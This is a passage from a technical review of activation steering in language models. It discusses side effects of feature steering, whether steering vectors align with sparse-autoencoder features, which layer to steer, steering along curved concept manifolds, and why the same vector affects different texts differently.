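To test steering, Mueller and colleagues set the feature most correlated with each concept to five times its highest normal value, then used probes at the last layer to measure the effect on all four concepts. This changed the intended concept as expected, but it also changed others. They divided the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on every value of the other concepts. The average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder. Since the other concepts have seven to nine values in total, a typical side effect was about half as large as the intended effect at a ratio of 0.25, and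 about 15% as large at 0.84.

Steering with two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features barely interacted and each must affect several concepts by itself. This can happen even if the directions are perpendicular. Suppose formality is one coordinate and cheerfulness another, but later layers also add half of the cheerfulness coordinate to formality. Making a text more cheerful then makes it more formal too, even though the effects of steering along both coordinates still add up.

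*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports a similar result in a much larger model. The vectors for five traits, including persistence and deference, had pairwise cosine similarities of at most 0.086, but steering with them produced overlapping behaviours. The nearly perpendicular directions for colour, shape and size in the synthetic images are therefore weaker evidence than they seemed that these features can be steered independently.

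In their main experiments, Mueller and colleagues steered with autoencoder features, so their results don't show that steering along the probes' own directions would have the same side effects. They also set features to five times their highest normal value, and probes trained on ordinary activations may give misleading results after such a large change. Grading the generated text for all four concepts would be a better test.

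### Looking for the concept inside the vector

Another way to check a steering vector is to break it into autoencoder features. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation* (2026), reasoned that if a vector encodes a concept, the feature for that concept should be among its main components. Shukla tested this on 950 concepts from AxBench and a second collection, using four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B. The right feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts, which was not significantly better than chance for any method at any layer. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on the output but were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

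AxBench's list of concepts comes from autoencoders with about 16,000 features each, so 20 features chosen at random would include the right one for about one out of 950 concepts. The best result, 0.4%, corresponds to about four out of 950.

However, a good steering vector can easily fail this test. An autoencoder is trained on activations, whereas a steering vector is typically a difference between activations. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that steering vectors fall outside the autoencoder's training distribution and contain negative amounts of some features, which the autoencoder cannot represent. For example, a vector that shifts writing from casual to formal may consist largely of a negative amount of a "casual" feature.

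A cutoff of 20 features may also be too strict, because the right feature could contribute to a vector without being in its top 20. In the study of five traits, it took 48 to 113 features to account for half of each vector's squared length. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tests steering vectors built from 100 to 1,500 features.

The most serious problem is that the test may look for the wrong feature. In AxBench, the feature whose label matched a concept was often not the one that best tracked it. Mueller and colleagues also cite a finding that the features that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) recommends steering with output features. A good steering vector might therefore contain a concept's output features while the test looks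 for an input feature. For the same reason, AxBench may understate how well autoencoder features can steer.

Shukla's result is good evidence that steering vectors don't resemble the labelled features, but only weak evidence that they don't encode the concepts. One could calibrate the test by mixing a known feature's direction with realistic noise and checking how often the test detects that feature.

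Some vectors seemed to line up with autoencoder features, but mostly with those for formatting and syntax. AxBench's training data could explain this, because GPT-4o mini writes the texts with the concept and the Gemma model writes the ones without it. A difference of means then also includes the difference between the two models' writing styles.

### Which layer to steer

The layer that separates a concept best may not be the best one to steer. Late layers often have the tightest clusters because all the earlier layers have contributed to them, but few layers remain to act on a change. None remain after the last layer, so a steering vector added there changes each token's score by nearly the same amount in every context. If it adds 2 to the score of "happy" and nothing to the other scores, the odds of "happy" rise by a factor of 7.4 at every position, whether or not the word fits the sentence.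 Steering at an earlier layer lets the remaining layers combine the change with the context, perhaps by raising the score of a cheerful word that fits. But if the layer is too early, the model may not have computed the concept yet.

Billa studied which layer to steer for questions with one-token answers, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". The readout score was useful for choosing the layer. It measures how often the right token ranks first when a layer's activations go straight to the model's last stage. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the score was zero for the first 16 layers and then rose sharply. Across layers, its rank correlation with the effect of steering was between 0.72 and 0.87 for five kinds of question. Both rise with depth, but a correlation of 0.51 remained after Billa controlled for depth.

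The table shows how much steering raised the probability of the target answer at the layer where steering worked best, the layer with the highest readout score, and the layer where a trained probe was most accurate.

| Kind of question | Best layer | Highest readout | Most accurate probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.034 |

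The readout column leaves out the final layer, where the score behaves oddly. This matters for geography, because the score was highest there and steering had almost no effect.

The probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, so their accuracy was little help in choosing a layer. This may be partly because accuracy is a poor measure for such unbalanced data. Only 10 of the 433 sequence questions had the answer "November", which Billa steered towards. If the probes had to tell these 10 from the rest, a probe that always answered "no" would have been right 98% of the time.

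Billa also trained a small non-linear network to correct the activations before the readout. For sequences, this gave the right answer 91% of the time at layer 5, where the plain readout never did. Billa concludes that the answer is already present but not yet in a form that the output can use. However, the added network has about 2.4 million parameters, so it might itself have learned that Thursday follows Wednesday.

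In AxBench, steering worked better at earlier layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference of means detected concepts equally well at layers 10 and 20, but its steering score fell from 0.297 at layer 10 to 0.178 at layer 20. In Gemma-2-9B, the score fell from 0.322 at layer 20 to 0.158 at layer 31. Billa found the opposite pattern in Gemma-2-2B, where steering worked best at layers 22 to 24 and did almost nothing at layer 13.

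The difference between the two tasks probably explains most of this conflict. Billa's task is to make one particular token come next, so success depends on whether the vector raises that token's score. AxBench requires several sentences that bring in a topic, follow an instruction and stay fluent, so the later layers have more to compute. Wu and colleagues also tuned the steering strength and used an instruction-tuned version of the model, while Billa generally added the difference of means at its original length.

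Billa's questions are close to the case neural collapse theory covers. The concept is a next token, which is a training class, and the best layers are near the end. The theory gives no reason to prefer the last layers for topics and traits.

### Concepts on curves

Adding more of a fixed vector moves an activation along a straight line, but the values of a concept may lie on a curve. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. Probes identified the distribution's mean from nine options between 300 and 700, with accuracy rising from 87% at the first layer to 99% at the last.

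The average activations for each of the nine means lay on a curve. When Sarfati and colleagues steered in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700, the predictions around 500 had a much larger spread than the original standard deviation of 100, whereas following the curve kept the spread close to 100. A probe that could tell 300 from 350 became less accurate for pairs of higher means, so no single direction worked along the whole curve.

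A straight path could have worked in principle. The log of a normal density is quadratic, so averaging the log densities for means of 300 and 700 with the same spread gives, up to a constant, the log density for a mean of 500 with that spread. If the last stage of a model computed ideal log probabilities linearly, the midpoint of the straight line would give the right prediction. The distortion therefore depends on how this model represents the numbers, and another model might not show it.

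Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found curves for more familiar concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday and averaged the activations for each answer. The seven averages formed a loop in calendar order. If the loop were a perfect circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be 0.22 radii from the centre and between 0.8 and 1.2 radii from every day, so it wouldn't clearly represent any of them.

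Steering along the straight line made the model's answer jump between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. Steering along the curve moved the answer through Tuesday and then Wednesday. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, outputs along the curved paths were on average 2.8 times closer to those the model produces without steering.

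This comparison favours the curve, because Wurgaft and colleagues drew it through the average activations for the days in between. Their reverse test is more convincing. They searched for activations that would make the output move naturally through the days, and the path they found followed the curve more closely than the straight line did (an R² of 0.77 compared with 0.42 for weekdays). Both paths start and end at the same points, so the shape matters for producing the values in between but hardly at all for replacing Monday with Thursday.

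### Texts that respond differently

The same vector can also work on one text and fail on another. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. For each text, they consider the line from its activation to that of a fluent text that expresses the target concept. A steering vector built from many texts has a part along this line and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles also contains other concepts, so it can make the target concept appear sooner or hold it back, depending on its direction.

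*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) argues that one can estimate the size of the sideways part but can't tell from the difference between two activations whether it will help, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference. In experiments with 100 concepts, some sideways directions made the concept appear quickly and others slowly. The paper also describes a trade-off in which a stronger sideways push brings out the concept earlier but makes the text break down earlier too.

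Any vector splits into a part along a given line and a part at right angles to it, so the cylinder itself is not a discovery. The evidence is the consistent differences between sideways directions. Gao and colleagues also argue, correctly, that concepts must overlap because a model has more of them than dimensions, but the overlap can be tiny. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.016, so counting dimensions doesn't show that overlap is large enough to make steering fail.

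If the right steering direction varies from text to text, one remedy is to adapt the vector to each input, which *MetaSteer* (2026) supports. Another would be to make the activations vary less.

### Tight clusters and degrees of a concept

Tight clusters should make it easier to switch a concept on or off, but harder to control its degree. This is a prediction from the geometry, and none of the steering studies varied the clustering to test it. If all texts without a concept had the same activation, a given vector would affect them all in the same way, which would remove the differences between texts that Gao and colleagues describe.

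But if the seven days of the week formed a simplex instead of a circle, steering from Monday to Thursday would leave the scores of the other five days unchanged, as steering from cat to truck did for the other classes in the collapsed classifier. The answer would switch directly from Monday to Thursday, avoiding unrelated words but also skipping Tuesday and Wednesday.

The switch becomes more abrupt as the scores grow. With ten classes and scores ten times as large as in the cat and truck calculation, the truck's share of the two classes' combined probability rises from 10% to 90% as α goes from 0.40 to 0.60. With scores a hundred times as large, the same rise occurs between 0.49 and 0.51.

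Many traits come in degrees. If mildly annoyed and furious texts all had the same "angry" activation, there would be no activation for mild annoyance to steer towards, and the later layers would not have been trained on activations between calm and angry. Controlling the degree requires activations to spread out along the concept's direction, as the theorem of Liu and colleagues predicts, with little spread in other directions. The directional CDNV counts spread along the concept's direction as noise, so training a model to lower it could remove the differences in degree that someone wants to control.
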